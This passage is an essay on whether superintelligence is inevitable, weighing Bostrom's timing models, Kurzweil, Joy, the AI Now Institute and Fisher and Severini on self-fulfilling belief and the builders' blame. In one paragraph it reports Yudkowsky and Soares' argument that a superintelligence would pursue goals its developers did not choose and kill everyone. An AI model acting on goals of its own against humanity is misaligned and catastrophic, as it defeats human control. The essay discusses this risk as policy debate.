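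Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. That precedent was less encouraging than he thought, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. But he did expect commercial technologies to be harder to police than military ones. He thought relinquishment would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, and scientists willing to expose violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

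Ray Kurzweil agreed about the dangers and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. Joy's essay quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through." But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected enormous progress against cancer and other diseases, and much longer lives. He doubted that many people would want to return to the poverty and disease that most of humanity lived with two centuries earlier. He thought giving up whole fields of research would be "economic suicide" and would leave the most dangerous knowledge to terrorists and other irresponsible people, though he supported narrower restrictions, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Fortune (2017) reported that he still thought AI would do far more good than harm in the long run.

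Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot choose the goals an AI ends up with after training, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing its own goals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, but that they still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

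Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition. That position could appeal to people who never want superintelligence and to people who want it as soon as it is safe, so the poll does not show how many people share these fears.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

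His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

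Waiting might make the technology safer, but more people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the delay that maximises average life expectancy. Let p be the risk of extinction from launching today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

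or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to nine cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When the risk is 50%, the longest delay makes sense if safety improves at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom suspects that safety research would go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers could study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also thinks people who are old, ill or poor have more reason than others to want an early launch, because they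 have less to lose or less time to wait.

The acceptable risk in these figures is so high mainly because the model counts only people who are already alive, who would each lose 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely. In a note posted with an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the best timeline, all things considered, depends on other important factors.

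The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient accepts a risk to her own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as mostly a case for speeding up AI, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### If it is coming anyway

People care about when and how they die, even though death is inevitable. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive can likewise care about when it arrives, how safe it is and who controls it. Bostrom's model illustrates how much the date alone could matter, even if superintelligence arrives either way. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting a little over nine years reduces the risk to 19% and raises the average by 210 years, to about 910.

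Who owns human-level AI could matter as much as when it arrives, because different owners could use the same technology very differently. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI development into the military.

Joy's essay in Wired describes how belief in inevitability can discourage people from asking such questions. When he first read a book about nanotechnology, progress seemed "perhaps inevitable" to him, and he felt less pressure to solve problems in the present. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

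Kurzweil draws a more reasonable conclusion from inevitability. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that these technologies "cannot be stopped", so broad relinquishment would only distract people from developing laws, ethical standards and defences. If he is right, it makes sense to work on those instead. But even a small chance of stopping a very dangerous technology could justify some effort, so his conclusion requires near-certainty that it can't be stopped. Even then, people would have to decide which uses of the technology are good before they could write laws or build defences.

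### If it would be terrible

People who hope that nobody will build something terrible are assuming that those who see the danger can act on it together. As in the race between two powers, each side can have good reason to build something that both would rather do without.

Work can also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Joy's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its scientific leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, joined because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued that it should continue because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, should know about atomic weapons. Joy thinks a more likely reason was momentum, since the first test was only about two months away. The physicists went ahead even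 though an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a later one put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

A technology's danger can still affect whether it arrives, because danger gives people a motive to prevent it, though the motive doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone should slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that anyone will build it, provided that the people in charge are likely to believe the evidence and can coordinate.

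People can also fail to build something they all want. Bostrom compares a permanent delay to the hesitation of a swimmer who has decided to go in but stops at the edge of cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain her behaviour only if she discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Decision-makers might similarly think "not today" every time a launch date arrived.

Such a delay could happen without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose that the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, so they would rather wait a few decades for a safer system. Decades later, other healthy, middle-aged people are in charge, and they would rather wait too. Superintelligence might then never arrive, even though every generation wanted it eventually. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if a single country or an international body controls the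 decision.

### Whether inevitability excuses the builders

Philosophers often accept that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. By this principle, if humanity cannot prevent human-level AI, it has no duty to do so, but it does not follow that nobody is to blame for building it.

Much of the case for practical inevitability is that people *will not* stop the work, not that they *cannot*. The principle does not excuse people from doing what they merely refuse to do. For example, a man still has a duty to keep his promise even if everyone knows he will break it.

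It also matters whose abilities are in question. No engineer can prevent human-level AI alone, but an engineer can usually resign, so the principle leaves open whether she has a duty to resign. Joy wrote that if he came to believe his own work was making the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop. He also cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, who called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Several governments might also be able to stop a technology together even if none could do it alone.

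A common reply is that someone else would do the work. That affects how much a refusal would achieve, but not whether the person can refuse. Even a small difference can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose that the risk of extinction from launching superintelligence is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and that one company's withdrawal delays the launch by a month. The delay lowers the risk by about 0.44 percentage points, or about 36 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. By comparison, about five million people would die of ordinary causes during that month. If the risk were much lower or safety progress slower, the delay would do more harm than good.

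Inability is also a poor excuse for people who caused it. A borrower who gambles away the money cannot repay it, but he is still at fault. Likewise, if companies start an AI race that later becomes impossible to stop, their inability to stop it doesn't excuse them for starting it.

Finally, a duty to avoid something is different from blame for doing it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for an action they could not have avoided. For example, an executive might enthusiastically approve a reckless project, unaware that a device in her brain would have made her approve it if she had hesitated. She could not have avoided approving it, but the device did nothing, and she still seems to be at fault. Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion, so anyone who argues that inevitability removes blame has to take a side in that dispute.

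Builders have a better defence if they argue that building is right. Kurzweil does this when he claims that abandoning the research would leave it to irresponsible people. A careful company could make the same argument for staying in the race, and it would deserve credit if its participation made the outcome safer. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, so the defence needs evidence of what the company does differently.

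### Who profits from the idea

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability". People assume that if one company does not build it, another will. According to the institute, this assumption helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists. The institute cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

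The institute adds that people can use the promise of AGI to justify almost any sacrifice. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it. The institute replies that dealing with climate change also requires political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. It similarly objects that people who make predictions about AGI treat nurses and other employees as bystanders, even though these workers know a great deal about how AI should be introduced into their jobs.

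Many people who expect human-level AI warn others about it, which seems to count against this explanation. Fisher and Severini describe how Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI and signed a public statement that it might cause human extinction. The institute answers that warnings also help the industry, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage the United States to race against China. This may be true of some warnings, but it does not explain why Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban that would destroy the industry's main business.

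The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested almost the opposite motive. According to Fisher and Severini, he accuses some chief executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect them from new competitors. If a wish to promote AI and a wish to restrict it can both explain the same warnings, guessing at motives is not a reliable way to judge whether the warnings are correct.

A claim can also be true even if the person making it profits from it. An umbrella seller who predicts rain may be right, but a sensible customer would check another forecast. Suppose there is a 95% chance that company leaders would say AGI is near if it were, and a 90% chance if it were not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is near should raise that estimate only to about 51% after hearing them say so. If the chances were 80% and 20% for an independent forecaster, hearing the same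 claim from that forecaster should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

The AI Now Institute's charge is therefore a good reason to discount what companies say about AGI, but it is not evidence that AGI will never arrive. The institute claims that the promise of AGI hides how shallow current models are. That claim needs technical evidence, and the evidence the institute gives dates from 2025 or earlier. Models have since made large gains on long software tasks and unfamiliar games.

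### Whether belief can make it true

Fisher and Severini divide writers on the future of AI into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who do not expect it to. Both groups have a strong and a weak version. The sceptics they identify include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

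| | Transformationalists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The transformation is certain (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) | Nobody can predict technology so far ahead, or such predictions should not be a priority (Boden, Acemoglu) |
| Weak | The transformation is likely (Bostrom) | Long-range prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong models (Modis) |

Neither group has to take a view on whether the transformation would be good. Hinton and Andreessen both expect AI to matter enormously, but Hinton is afraid of it and Andreessen is enthusiastic. Fisher and Severini think such differences have little to do with technical knowledge. Hinton attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

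They also suspect that confident predictions influence more cautious ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences organised by the people who ran the surveys, and people who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply. If many respondents got their expectations from writers like Kurzweil, the surveys were not an independent check on his views.

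Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain to arrive want to be first, so they invest more and take more risks, which makes AGI more likely. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

Believing that AGI is inevitable can make it more likely to be built. The belief matters most when each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides build even if neither thinks AGI is inevitable. The belief can also have the opposite effect. A company that is sure a rival will win may stop competing, and warnings that AGI is coming may lead governments to intervene.

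Belief can attract funding to a project, but it can't make an impossible project succeed. In the 1980s the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI. Military hopes and fear of Japanese competition drove the programme, much as fear of China drives AI spending today. The AI Now Institute describes the initiative as a failure even by its own standards.

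It is hard to tell whether a belief is self-fulfilling, because good research results would increase both confidence and investment. Better evidence would be spending that rose before the results improved, or company records showing that executives approved a project only because they expected a rival to build the same thing. Researchers could also look for cases where people changed their minds about a rival for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a false intelligence report, and check whether spending then changed.

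The Manhattan Project comes close to such a case. Fear of a German bomb helped to start it, so a belief about a rival sped up the weapon's development. But the work continued after Germany was no longer a rival, because the project had momentum and the United States was still at war with Japan. If AI is similar, persuading people that human-level AI is not inevitable would do more to prevent it early in a race than late, when companies have built data centres and expect to make money from them.
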